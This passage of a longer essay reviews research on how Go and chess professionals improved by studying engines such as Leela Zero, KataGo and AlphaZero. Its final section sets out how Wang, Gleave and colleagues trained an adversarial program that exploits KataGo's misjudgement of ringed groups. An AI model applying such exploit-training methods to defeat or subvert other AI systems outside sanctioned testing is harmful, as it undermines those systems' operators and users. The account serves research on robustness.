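Shin and colleagues used the engine Leela Zero to calculate the gap for 1,357,523 moves by 357 Korean professionals between January 2014 and March 2020. The mean was 3.49 points of win probability but the median was only 1.68, so a minority of bad moves caused much of the loss. Games averaged 216 moves, or 108 per player, so a typical player would have lost about 377 points in a game. This is possible only because the opponent's mistakes kept raising the player's win probability again.

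### Before and after the open-source engines

AlphaGo's game records showed its moves but not the alternatives it had rejected, or how it would have answered a different reply. Players often heatedly debated the reasons for its moves. Leela Zero came out on 25 October 2017, and developers built study tools such as Lizzie around engines like it. These tools show several promising moves, the win probability for each, and the continuation the engine predicts.

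In the Korean games, the gap barely changed between AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol in March 2016 and October 2017. It then fell clearly over moves 1 to 50, but not over moves 51 to 140, where it was largest. Shin and colleagues found the same timing when they tracked the first 50 moves month by month and controlled for differences between players. They concluded that professionals learned from the engines' reasoning processes rather than their actions. "Reasoning" overstates what the tools provide, since they give evaluations and continuations and the player still has to work out why a move is good.

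Military service provided a comparison group. South Korean men must serve for 18 to 24 months before they turn 29. Players in the military could enter at most one tournament a month, and they had neither the time nor the computers to study with engines. Their gap showed no significant change. After October 2017, players with access improved by 0.278 points more than players in the military, with a standard error of 0.094.

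Service itself could have held the players back, so Shin and colleagues ran the same comparison on players who served in 2015, before AlphaGo. They found a difference of 0.081 points (standard error 0.090). The 95 per cent interval, from about −0.10 to 0.26, just excludes an effect as large as 0.278 in either direction.

This is good evidence that access to engines mattered, but it is much less informative about the effect of AlphaGo's games. Between March 2016 and October 2017, players outside the military had an estimated advantage of 0.076 points, with a standard error of 0.133. That is compatible with anything from an extra improvement of 0.34 points to a relative decline of 0.18, so the games could have helped as much as the engines did later.

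For most of that period, professionals also had few games to learn from. Until the end of 2016, they had little more than AlphaGo's ten formal games against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol. Master's sixty online games appeared only ten months before Leela Zero, and DeepMind's fifty self-play games five months before it. If professionals needed half a year to learn from these games, their improvement would appear in this study as an effect of the engines.

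### What results can teach about one move

There is a separate reason to doubt that game results alone taught professionals much. Suppose the best move in some position gives a player an even chance, and the move they actually play lowers it to 46.5 per cent, a loss about equal to the average gap. The player wants to detect the difference with a two-sided 5 per cent test that succeeds 80 per cent of the time. The number of games they need from that position is

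*n* = [1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.465 × 0.535)]² / 0.035² ≈ 1,600.

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent error rate and the 0.84 from the 80 per cent success rate. The square roots measure how much single results vary, and 0.035 is the difference to detect. This estimate is still low, because it assumes the player already knows that the better move wins half the time. If they had to measure both moves, they would need about 3,200 games with each.

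Professionals almost never face the same position twice. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) found that 99 per cent of professional games had diverged from every earlier game in their database by move 21.

The published version of that paper describes a possible case of players failing to learn from results. By the engine's evaluation, professionals' first ten moves got slightly better during the 1980s and then slightly worse. Shin and colleagues suggest that players may have found better openings, not fully appreciated their value and gone back to weaker ones. The pattern is faint and the explanation is a guess, but it fits the calculation, since a small improvement is hard to detect in results this noisy.

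Engines learn from equally noisy results, but they have far more of them. Even AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million training games would provide 1,600 games each for only about 3,000 positions, so its network has to generalise from similar positions, as people do. When such an engine gives a move a 46.5 per cent chance of winning, that estimate is based on the results of a huge number of related games. The analysis that professionals studied therefore also came from game results, and from far more games than any human could play.

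### Why players could trust the analysis

Players could not directly check whether 46.5 per cent was right, but they could check whether a program that chose its moves by such numbers won its games, which takes very few games. If two players are equally strong, the chance that one of them wins the first six games is 2 × 0.5⁶ ≈ 0.03. Six straight wins therefore pass the same 5 per cent test that takes 1,600 games for a single move, and Master had won sixty. If its evaluations had been badly wrong in the positions that came up, it would have chosen bad moves and leading professionals would have beaten it at least occasionally.

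Players couldn't download AlphaGo, so the strength of the engines they could download had to be shown separately. *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2021) compares Go programs on the Elo scale. Older programs such as Crazy Stone scored below 2,000, the best humans about 3,800, and the new engines far above 4,000.

The same paper quotes Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player in 2020, on how study had changed. Players used to replay a game together and discuss which move was the mistake. He said engines had made this almost meaningless, because they show the accurate win probability after every move. A drop from 60 to 40 per cent is an error, and a drop from 80 to 20 is a critical mistake.

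Shin trusted the engine's individual numbers because it wins games. That is reasonable on average, but winning doesn't guarantee that the number is right in any particular position. A player with doubts could at least try their own move against the engine and see what happened, as Kasparov eventually did with the bishop move that had made him suspect Deep Blue.

Professionals needed both the wins and the analysis. AlphaGo's games gave them reason to believe its moves were good but did little to help them find other good moves themselves. They would have had no reason to copy the moves of an engine that gave detailed evaluations but lost to them.

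### Memorised moves or better judgement

A professional could lower their Human-AI Gap by memorising engine moves without understanding them. Shin and colleagues tested this in 2023 on 5.8 million moves from the first 60 moves of professional games played between 1950 and 2021. They graded the moves with KataGo instead of Leela Zero. Their Decision Quality Index, which is 100 minus the Human-AI Gap, stayed fairly flat for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017.

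About 60 per cent of the moves differed from KataGo's first choice, and these improved by a similar amount, so copying that first choice cannot be the whole explanation. Memorisation could still explain some of these moves, because study tools also show the second and third choices, and a player who had memorised a line from Leela Zero would differ from KataGo wherever the two engines disagreed.

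Moves 21 to 50 improved too, although by then nearly every game had reached a new whole-board position. This doesn't rule out memorization, because a player can reach move 25 in a position nobody has seen and still play the next eight moves in one corner from memory.

Shin and colleagues also looked at how players replied when an opponent first departed from the engine's choices. These replies improved too, although someone who had memorised only the engine's main line would have had no prepared answer. This is probably the best of the tests, but a professional studying with an engine would also look up replies to the most common human departures.

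The researchers also measured novelty. In each game, they found the first move that created a sequence not seen in any earlier game in the database. After superhuman engines appeared, this move came earlier than the previous trend would suggest. New moves had been 0.61 points worse than other moves on average, but the gap shrank to 0.09 points. Players might have seen these moves in private sessions with an engine, so the researchers added 600,000 engine moves to the database and dated them just before superhuman engines appeared, but the rise in novelty hardly changed.

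Together, the tests make pure memorisation unlikely, and Shin and colleagues conclude only that. The tests don't show whether the engines made players more inventive, or whether greater inventiveness led to better moves. Players may well have memorised many corner sequences and shapes from engines and then used judgement to decide when to play each one. None of the tests would distinguish that from a deeper understanding of the game.

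### Who gained most

Choi and Kang, who also counted professionals' corner patterns, graded moves with colleagues in *How does artificial intelligence improve human decision‐making?* (2025). They analysed 749,190 moves, the first thirty from each of 24,973 major games played between 2015 and 2019. Before strong engines were public, the average move was 2.47 points worse than the engine's best. Afterwards the difference shrank by about 0.756 points, or 30.5 per cent. Professionals aren't allowed to use engines during a game, so they must have learned to play better beforehand.

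Most of the gain came from avoiding bad mistakes. In the 2021 draft, Choi and colleagues reported that players made 0.15 to 0.50 fewer moves per game that lost at least 10 points, and that their worst mistake in a game became 4 to 7 points smaller.

Go players of every skill level improved. Choi and colleagues contrast this with chess, where only less skilled players had benefited from training with early computers. Weaker Go players still improved more than stronger ones. Top professionals had converged on the engines' openings more than others had, but they had fewer errors to correct and so had less room to improve.

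The result may also indicate whether professionals learned more from AlphaGo's games or from engine analysis. In the past, leading players had an advantage because they could discuss new ideas with one another. If professionals had learned mostly from the game records alone, the strongest should have gained most, since they were best able to work out the reasons behind AlphaGo's moves. An engine that scores every mistake helps weaker professionals at least as much as stronger ones. This argument is only suggestive, because weaker professionals also had more room to improve, which could produce the same pattern.

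In the draft, younger players also gained more. Those under 28 when the first strong engine became public improved by 0.21 to 0.27 points more than older players, and teenagers gained the most, followed by players in their twenties. Choi and colleagues attribute this to openness to new technology and skill in using it. That is plausible, but younger players may just have had more time to study.

### The engine as teacher and judge

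All these studies use engines to grade players who had been studying with engines. Both the Korean study and Choi's used Leela Zero to grade moves, and South Korea's national team trained with it. As with the corner patterns, copying an engine's mistake would look like an improvement.

A professional confessed to cheating with an engine in an online game in September 2020. Shin and colleagues calculated that her mean gap over the first 50 moves was 1.02 points in that game, compared with 2.35 in her other 51 games. They present this as validation of the measure. It shows that the measure detects engine moves, but the measure would do so whether or not those moves were good.

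The 2023 study partly answers the objection because it used KataGo to evaluate play. KataGo would not share a quirk peculiar to Leela Zero, and the improvement still appeared. But professionals studied with KataGo too, and engines that learn from self-play in similar ways may make some of the same mistakes.

In the 2020 study, winners had a mean gap of 3.43 points over the first 150 moves of a game, compared with 3.88 for losers. A smaller gap was associated with beating another human, which suggests that the gap measures more than resemblance to an engine.

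This reply is weaker than it looks. Whatever win probability one player loses, the other gains. The difference between the two players' total gaps must therefore roughly equal the change in win probability over the same stretch of the game. With 75 moves each, that is

75 × (3.88 − 3.43) ≈ 34 points.

By move 150, the engine's estimate of the eventual winner's chances had risen from about 50 per cent to about 84, so it could usually identify the winner by that point. But that result is little evidence that its evaluations are accurate at move 20, where professionals improved, and it doesn't show that their openings in 2019 were better than those of 2015.

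Results between professionals can show whether a group that learned more began to beat a group that learned less, but not whether all of them improved, because one player wins and one loses however much both have learned. Choi and colleagues found that younger players' chance of winning rose by about 3 percentage points after February 2017. This is the best evidence here that doesn't depend on an engine's evaluations, but players in their early twenties might have gained on players in their forties over nearly three years anyway. A cleaner test would have professionals play the same fixed opponent, such as an old engine that gives them handicap stones, before and after they studied with engines.

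### Dates, trends and the middle game

The studies also use different dates for the engines' arrival. The Korean study starts from October 2017, when Leela Zero came out. Choi and colleagues use the February 2017 update of its predecessor, Leela, as they did for the corner patterns. The 2023 study treats 2016 and 2017 as a single transition.

If Choi and colleagues are right, players could already use a strong engine for eight months of the period that the Korean study treats as having games but no engines. Their own date of February 2017 doesn't separate the two influences either, because Leela's update came about a month after Master's sixty games. They report that move quality rose immediately after that date, but either the games or the engine could have caused the rise.

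Professionals learned something from the games alone, since they were copying Master's early corner invasion by the spring of 2017. The Korean gap may have barely moved because a few new opening moves have little effect on a 50-move average. Most likely, the games gave professionals a few new ideas, and professionals then used engines to correct many more of their ordinary decisions. The sample-size calculation supports this explanation better than the dates do.

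Professionals might also have been improving regardless of their tools, but that would not explain why their improvement sped up or why it differed between countries. In the 2021 draft, move quality was rising by 0.007 points per quarter before February 2017, and by a further 0.116 points per quarter afterwards. Players in China and South Korea improved by 0.23 to 0.32 points more than players in Japan, where interest in AlphaGo was much lower. The comparison between countries does not separate the effect of AlphaGo's games from that of the engines, though, because greater interest in AlphaGo would lead people to study both.

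A newer study suggests that professional style, at least, was already changing. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) examined tournament games from 1980 to 2026, about 150 for each four-year period. They treated groups of stones and disputed areas as points in a network and used KataGo to estimate how strongly they affect one another. They say strategic tension is high when one move can change the prospects of several groups and areas at once. This tension was stable until 2007, then rose to a peak between 2016 and 2019.

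Cerioli and colleagues connect the first rise with early programs such as Crazy Stone. Those programs were far weaker than professionals, so a change in human fashion seems more likely. The measure also describes style rather than quality, since beginners' games have the highest tension. The first rise is therefore not evidence that moves were getting better before AlphaGo, but it is a reason not to credit engines with every later change in how professionals play.

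The disagreement about the middle game is smaller than it first appears. The Korean study found no improvement at moves 51 to 140. In the 2021 draft, the extra improvement of younger players shrinks as later moves are included but stays positive, going from 0.209 points over moves 1 to 30 to 0.053 over moves 1 to 180. If the whole effect came from the first thirty moves, averaging it over 180 would give

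0.209 × 30 / 180 ≈ 0.035.

The small remainder works out at about 0.02 points per move after move 30, which is close to nothing.

The researchers explain this differently. Shin and colleagues think the best move gets harder to find as more stones interact, until players have fewer options near the end of the game. Choi and colleagues suggest that the opening is the most uncertain part and that moves become easier to evaluate as the board fills up. Their explanation fits badly with a gap that grows towards the middle of the game.

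Their better suggestion is that a professional who plays 100 games with an engine will see similar opening moves 100 times but each middle-game position only once. If that is right, players improved most where they had practised most, and memory could explain more of the improvement than the 2023 tests might suggest.

Professionals still find the middle game difficult. Cerioli and colleagues found that in balanced positions, human error rates rise steadily through the late middle game, while those of the engines in their sample seem to stay low. They think professionals have learned to play more complex positions than their predecessors did but still handle them less well than engines do.

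## AlphaZero and what grandmasters learned from chess engines

Chess players had been using superhuman engines for well over a decade before Go professionals had any to study with. Silver, Hubert and colleagues write in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) that chess programs kept progressing beyond human level for two decades after Deep Blue beat Kasparov. During that time, it became possible for anyone with a computer to check a grandmaster's published notes. Albert Silver, for example, used Komodo 8 to correct one of John Nunn's verdicts on Deep Blue.

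### Chess computers as training partners

Weaker players used chess computers as opponents long before engines could correct grandmasters. The computers went on sale in Western Europe in 1977 but reached the Soviet Union only after 1989 because of microchip shortages, according to INSEAD Knowledge. Gaessler and Piezunka (2023) used this delay to measure what people gained from playing against a machine. *Training with AI*, in its working paper version, covers 1.6 million tournament games played by more than 50,000 people between 1970 and 2000. The published version uses a smaller sample of over 500,000 games by over 20,000 players, according to the Max Planck Institute's *Training with AI* page.

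For the years after 1977, the estimated effect is

(change in performance in the West) − (change in performance in the Soviet Union),

so anything that affected both regions equally cancels out. Western players improved from 1977, and Soviet players began to catch up from 1989.

The Soviet Union was opening up and then collapsing in those years, so its players' results could have changed for many other reasons. But Gaessler and Piezunka found that players improved more with White than with Black, and early chess computers were better opponents for a person playing White. Greater freedom to travel would hardly explain that difference. Only players weaker than the machines available at the time gained, and players with few chess events nearby gained more than others. The machines therefore seem to have replaced human opponents who were hard to find.

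Chess computers were not a perfect replacement for human opponents. Players with access to them were less successful at exploiting an opponent's blunder. Gaessler and Piezunka explain this by the machines' consistency, since machines don't get tired, while people lose concentration and make gross mistakes. But early chess computers played at best like amateurs, so they must have made plenty of bad moves. Their owners probably lacked practice against the kinds of mistakes humans make.

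Stronger players gained nothing at first, perhaps because they could already beat the engines and had little to learn from them. Go professionals at every level improved once they had engines stronger than any of them.

### AlphaZero against Stockfish

Until 2017, the engines that corrected grandmasters were themselves full of grandmasters' ideas. Silver and colleagues describe how Stockfish then evaluated a position, before adding the results of its search:

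*v* = *w*₁φ₁ + *w*₂φ₂ + *w*₃φ₃ + …

Each φ is a feature that people chose, such as the pieces on the board, the pawn structure or the safety of the king. Each weight *w* came from a mixture of manual and automatic tuning.

DeepMind's AlphaZero replaced these features with a neural network that learned only from games against itself, in the same way as AlphaGo Zero. (It needed a separate network for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that one trained for chess can't play Go well.) Chess has draws, so the network predicts the expected result instead of the chance of winning. With a win counted as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, that is

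*v* ≈ P(win) − P(loss).

This formula has no separate term for material. An extra knight raises *v* only to the extent that it makes winning more likely or losing less likely. *How AlphaZero Learns Chess*, an article on a study of the network, reports that AlphaZero's evaluation of material became more similar to Stockfish 8's for part of its training and then less similar.

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training, although it used 5,000 of Google's specialised processors to generate games. When playing, it examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. During training it independently discovered the twelve most common human openings and played each frequently, much as AlphaGo Zero had rediscovered some human joseki.

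DeepMind reported a 100-game match against Stockfish in December 2017 and a much longer one in the journal *Science* a year later.

| | First report, 2017 | *Science*, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| Thinking time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game, plus 15 seconds per move |
| Stockfish's hardware | 64 threads | 44 processor cores |

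The first result amazed some grandmasters. Peter Heine Nielsen, a longtime assistant to world champion Magnus Carlsen, said he had always wondered how it would be if a superior species landed on earth and showed people how they play chess. "I feel now I know," he added, as quoted in *Google's AlphaZero Destroys Stockfish In 100-Game Match*.

In *AlphaZero Chess*, Hikaru Nakamura objected that AlphaZero was basically using a Google supercomputer, while Stockfish was running on the equivalent of his laptop. He was partly mistaken. AlphaZero had needed thousands of processors for training, but it played the match on a single machine with four, and Stockfish ran on 64 threads, far more than a laptop offered.

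Stockfish's developers had better objections. Tord Romstad, one of its original authors, called the result "not particularly meaningful" in a statement that the forum user Pineta reproduced in *Reaction from Stockfish Author (statement)*. His team had worked hard to make Stockfish recognise critical moments and spend extra time on them, which is useless when every move gets exactly one minute. The Register's *Checkmate* (2017) quotes another critic who found the fixed time per move odd, since nearly all competitions give each player a total time for the whole game. Critics also thought that Stockfish had too little memory for storing positions it had already searched. ChessBase later gave the amount as 32 megabytes, but the AlphaZero report itself gives it as one gigabyte.

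The second match dealt with most of this. According to chess24, Stockfish used the same configuration as in the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), the leading engine competition, and could manage its own time. DeepMind also ran extra matches against a newer version of Stockfish and against Stockfish with a strong opening book. Other matches started from common human openings or from the positions used in the 2016 TCEC final, according to the paper's supplement, quoted by Chess for All Ages (2019). With the opening book, Stockfish finally won a substantial number of games as White, but not enough to win the match, according to *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* (2018).

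The critics were right that the first match had probably flattered AlphaZero. If *s* is a player's share of the points, the corresponding rating gap is

400 × log₁₀(*s* / (1 − *s*)).

AlphaZero scored 64 per cent against Stockfish in the first match, equivalent to a lead of about 100 Elo points, and 57.45 per cent in the second, or about 52 points. Stockfish's handicap in the first match may not explain the whole difference, because engines draw more often when they have longer to think, and draws narrow the rating gap. AlphaZero was still clearly the stronger program under the conditions of the second match, where it won 155 of the 161 games that had a winner.

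The hardware remained hard to compare, and DeepMind (2018) acknowledged that AlphaZero's chips were not directly comparable even with ordinary graphics processors. DeepMind also didn't release the program, so outsiders couldn't repeat the match, but they could build their own version. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source reimplementation, was still competing at the highest level of computer chess years later, as Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) note in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

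All of these objections are about the match conditions, not AlphaZero's moves. Chess players had been losing to engines for twenty years, and they may have stopped dismissing strange moves by a program that wins.

### Material for lasting pressure

AlphaZero's way of attacking struck strong players most. In *Game Changer*, the English grandmaster Sadler compared playing through its games to finding the lost notebooks of a great attacking player such as Alexander Alekhine.

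One of AlphaZero's most unusual ideas was a sacrifice with no immediate return. Schut and colleagues give an example from AlphaZero's calculations, in a position they also showed to a grandmaster. It is White's ninth move, and Black has knights on d4 and f6 and a bishop on g7, behind the f6 knight. The grandmaster chose 9.Be3, which develops the bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero played 9.Bg5, attacking the knight on f6. If Black drives the bishop away with a pawn (9...h6), it retreats to e3, the square the grandmaster chose. The position is then the same as after 9.Be3, with the same player to move, except that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7.

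The small difference matters in the line that follows:

1. Black castles, and White exchanges knights on d4 and captures the pawn there with the queen (10...O-O 11.Nxd4 exd4 12.Qxd4).
2. Black's remaining knight jumps to g4, which opens the bishop's diagonal to White's queen (12...Ng4).
3. White ignores the threat and takes the knight (13.hxg4). Black takes the queen, and White recaptures with the bishop (13...Bxd4 14.Bxd4).

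White has given up a queen, worth nine pawns on the usual scale, for a bishop, a knight and a pawn, worth seven. White has no checkmate or win of material to follow and just goes on developing. But Black's pawn on h6 leaves the king short of protection, and Schut and colleagues say that White is better. They say White would have a lost position if the pawn were still on h7. A player who compared the two positions on Lichess came to the same conclusion.

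After seeing AlphaZero's analysis, the grandmaster called 9.Bg5 "clever", but for different reasons. According to the preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), the grandmaster said that with a pawn on h6, Black's plan of advancing the f-pawn works less well and White's g-pawn has a target. The grandmaster didn't mention the queen sacrifice, which wasn't in the main line of the solution either. So an expert can agree with a move without accepting, or even seeing, the reason someone else considers most important.

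Stockfish later applied similar slow pressure without losing material. *The TCEC16 Computer Chess Superfinal* describes a game in which Stockfish, playing White, put a bishop on g7, deep in its opponent's position. The bishop had no immediate target, but it shut in Black's king and prepared a later attack. The only other example the commentator could think of was AlphaZero's 21.Bg7 against Stockfish in 2018.

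### Whether players adopted AlphaZero's ideas

*Game Changer*, which Sadler wrote with Natasha Regan, sorts AlphaZero's play into themes that people can study. One chapter covers the march of the rook's pawn, in which a player advances a pawn on the edge of the board towards the enemy king.

It is harder to establish whether grandmasters now do this more often because of AlphaZero. The economists Julio González-Díaz and Ignacio Palacios-Huerta studied the wider question of whether AlphaZero's ideas influenced people. They treated its appearance as an outside shock and compared what happened before and after. In the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AlphaZero Ideas* (2022), they claim to provide the first causal evidence that an AI system that learned without human teachers affects how people produce ideas.

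AlphaZero's influence on human players is hard to isolate. Gaessler and Piezunka could compare two regions that got chess computers twelve years apart, but AlphaZero's games reached players everywhere at about the same time. Leela Chess Zero came out within months and played in a similar way, so a player who began pushing the rook's pawn in 2019 could have picked up the habit from an engine at home. This may not matter much for judging influence, since Leela Chess Zero copied AlphaZero's method, but it does matter for knowing whether players learned from a few published games or from an engine they could use to analyze positions. In 2025, Schut and colleagues still described the work on adoption as raising preliminary questions.

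### How researchers extracted AlphaZero's concepts

A person who studies AlphaZero's games tends to find the themes that people already have names for. Schut and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, tried to avoid this by searching the network itself. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps to solve a task. They assumed that each concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activations, the thousands of numbers it computes internally for each position. A direction is a vector, *v*, and the search for one went like this:

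1. They took positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the program, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves. Choosing well in such a position probably requires something that the network learned late in training.
2. AlphaZero's search supplied the line of play it preferred and several lines it had rejected.
3. They looked for the vector *v* with the smallest total of absolute values that satisfies

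*v* · *z*⁺(*t*) ≥ *v* · *z*⁻(*t*) at every step *t*,

where *z*⁺ holds the activations along the preferred line and *z*⁻ those along a rejected one.

The product *v* · *z* is a score for how strongly the concept is present, so the condition requires a higher score all along the better line. If AlphaZero chose a line to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality reverses. Keeping the total small sets most entries of *v* to zero, which removes irrelevant information.

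Schut and colleagues tested the method on known concepts before looking for unknown ones. They found vectors for themes from a set of strategic puzzles, and the inequalities held in about 92 per cent of new cases. For concepts taken from Stockfish's evaluation, they held in 76 per cent.

Most vectors found this way are useless to a student because they describe a single position or something everybody knows, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters. One tested whether a concept could be taught. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished program on fewer than a fifth of the concept's example positions, trained it on some of those examples, and tested it on the rest. Training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games helped much less. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

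For the novelty filter, they ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games through AlphaZero's network. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from the activations of each set, and kept the concept only if

(error using human games) > (error using AlphaZero's games)

however many components they used. This removed another 27.1 per cent. Out of 1,000 candidates, 17 or 18 would pass both filters.

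The novelty filter is the weaker of the two. It detects patterns that are better represented in AlphaZero's games than in human ones, so it can pick out ideas that grandmasters already know but rarely get to play or avoid as too risky. The two sets of games also differed only modestly. In one late layer of the network, activations from AlphaZero's games had 8,269 independent directions, about 5 per cent more than the 7,857 for the human games.

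### What four grandmasters learned

The four grandmasters in the human test were Vladimir Kramnik, Gukesh Dommaraju, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. In the first phase, each attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations. In the third, they attempted new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The researchers randomly assigned puzzles to the first or third phase and never told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to. Like Roycroft with his endgame database, the grandmasters had to learn from examples without explanations.

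All four improved. The scores are anonymous:

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

(The paper gives the last change as 6 points, which would be correct for a score of 7 out of 16.) Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51.

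Across the 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, and call it statistically significant. That standard error looks too small. With eight rises, three ties, two falls and a total gain of 11 puzzles, even the most uniform set of whole-number changes gives a standard error of about 0.32. The average gain would then be at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is still fairly good evidence of improvement. A cruder test that counts only rises and falls is less favourable. If each were equally likely, a split of eight to two or worse would occur with probability

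2 × (45 + 10 + 1) / 2¹⁰ ≈ 0.11.

A bigger problem is that the study had no control group, so the grandmasters could have improved without learning a concept. They may have worked out after the second phase that the answers tended to be strange, quiet moves, and looked for those. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but reply that top players routinely look for unobvious ideas and so are less easily influenced than weaker players. That is reasonable, but a player who scored none out of twelve clearly hadn't been looking for the right ideas.

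As a control, the researchers trained the student network on random positions from AlphaZero's games. They could have run a similar control with the grandmasters by showing some of them solutions to unrelated AlphaZero puzzles in the second phase. If those players had improved as much as the others, the gain would have come from getting used to AlphaZero's style. But with four players and a few puzzles for each concept, this comparison would have been too small to settle much.

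The scores could overstate what the grandmasters learned because, as in the Go studies, answers were judged against the engine that taught the players. But requiring AlphaZero's move could also be too strict a standard. In the third phase, grandmasters often mentioned the move in their written comments and then chose another, which Schut and colleagues attribute to overthinking. They also suggest that people make practical choices that AlphaZero doesn't need to make, such as simplifying a better position to reduce the risk of a mistake.

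The grandmaster who had preferred 9.Be3 solved none of that concept's four puzzles at first and two of the four afterwards. The solution to one was a quiet bishop move that forced a black rook into passive defence before White started playing on the other side of the board. The solution to the other was also a bishop move, which stopped White's main pawn advance and gave Black's pieces more scope.

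By contrast, another grandmaster found AlphaZero's pawn advance in a first-phase position where White was a pawn down, but missed the queen move that was part of the plan. In a later puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero pushed the a-pawn. The grandmaster considered this move but rejected it because Black could keep the extra material with a rook move. AlphaZero evaluated the rook as misplaced there and kept pushing the pawn. The grandmaster therefore understood less of the idea than the correct answer in the first phase had suggested.

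This failure also supports the Lichess player's objection that people often recognize a concept in a position but don't play the move because they have missed something in the variations. Seeing more of AlphaZero's solutions would do little to help such a player, since it wouldn't give them AlphaZero's ability to calculate. The study can't distinguish a missing concept from a missed variation, because both produce a wrong answer.

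Schut and colleagues propose a version of their study in which grandmasters could play their own moves against AlphaZero and see its replies. A grandmaster who thought a rook move refuted AlphaZero's plan could then try it, as players already do with engines on their own computers.

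## What Go professionals and engines still get wrong, 2022 to 2026

Since late 2017, Go professionals have been able to try any move against an engine and see its reply, as Schut and colleagues proposed for grandmasters. Most South Korean professionals now use KataGo. After years of daily study, they still play many of its moves without being able to explain why the moves are good.

### Following the blue spot

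*AI is rewiring how the world's best Go players think* (2026), Michelle Kim's report for MIT Technology Review, describes how Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, starts every morning with KataGo. A blue spot on the study screen marks the program's first choice, and Shin moves stones around to work out why it chose that point. When he is preparing for a match, this takes up most of his waking hours.

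A 2022 Korean Baduk League study cited in the report found that Shin's moves match the engine's 37.5 per cent of the time, compared with an average of 28.5 per cent for all players. (Baduk is the Korean name for Go.) Even Shin departs from the engine's first choice on more than three moves in five, though many of those moves are almost as good. The figure doesn't measure understanding, because a memorised move counts the same as one he worked out.

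Kim Chae-young, one of the top female players, said that the intuition she had built over the years "turned out to be wrong" and that she needed time to abandon it. She now learns from the engine more by developing a gut feeling than by reasoning through each move. Nam Chi-hyung, a Go professor at Myongji University, told Michelle Kim that top players can copy the engine's moves but haven't worked out the general principles behind them.

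Hong Min-pyo, who coaches South Korea's national team, seems to disagree. He told the newspaper Dong-A Ilbo, in *‘알파고 쇼크 이후 10년’* (2026), that differences in how well professionals understand AI lead to differences in playing strength. But he and Nam may mean different things by "understand". A professional can know which engine move suits which situation, and how to continue after a bad reply, without knowing a principle that would produce the move. Similarly, Mednis had Belle's perfect analysis of the chess endgame but could not turn it into a method. None of these players took a test, though, and people aren't always good judges of what they understand.

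Professionals may stop understanding the engine's moves at a recognisable point in the game. An official of the Korea Baduk Association told the Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo, in *프로기사 연구 모임 시들*, that players often leave the engine's line once they can no longer follow it, and that fights in the centre tend to start at that point. This fits the studies of move quality, which found most of the improvement in the opening.

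Nate Morse, an American Go teacher and streamer, described a better way to study in an August 2026 interview with Lantz, in *go lives*. He guesses that a certain move should raise the score by, say, half a point, and then checks. If KataGo's score drops by three points instead, he has to work out why. A player who looks at KataGo's recommended move first gets the answer but never finds out what was wrong with their own idea. Morse thinks weaker players have become far too confident that they know the right move when KataGo's choice matches theirs.

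Some of the strongest players contradict the engine. Morse recalls commentaries in which Shin called KataGo's recommended move one of the program's errors and said a different move was correct. Morse doesn't give the positions, so it's hard to tell whether Shin was right. In 2022, computer scientists found a much clearer case of KataGo being wrong.

### A ring of stones

To capture a group of stones, a Go player has to occupy every empty point next to it. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is permanently safe, because the opponent can't fill both at once. Deciding which groups are safe is one of the most basic skills in the game.

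KataGo was bad at this when a group formed a closed ring around some enemy stones. It would treat the ring as safe even when the opponent was about to capture it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, found the weakness by training a second program to beat KataGo and do nothing else:

1. The attacker started with a randomly initialised network and played against a fixed copy of KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, so it wasn't learning to imitate KataGo.
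2. When the attacker searched ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. An ordinary engine assumes that its opponent thinks as it does.
3. The first opponents were early, weak versions of KataGo. Once the attacker won often enough, it faced later versions, and then versions that searched more.

The first successful attacker won on a technicality by tricking KataGo into passing, which let the attacker end the game while ahead under the rules for computer Go. After Wang and colleagues stopped KataGo from passing early and retrained the attacker, it learned to capture rings of stones.

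Without any search, KataGo lost all 1,048 games against this attacker. With 4,096 simulated continuations per move, which Wang and colleagues estimate is enough to make it much stronger than any human, it still lost 97 per cent of 1,000 games. More search helped, but not enough. KataGo lost 82 per cent of 50 games with a million continuations per move and 72 per cent of 50 with ten million, which would take over an hour per move on a high-end home computer. (With so few games, the last figure could really be anywhere from about 58 to 84 per cent.)

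For most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent, and it often corrected this only one move before the capture. A spectator watching the win probability, or a player checking the game afterwards with the same engine, would have had no warning until at least the last few moves.

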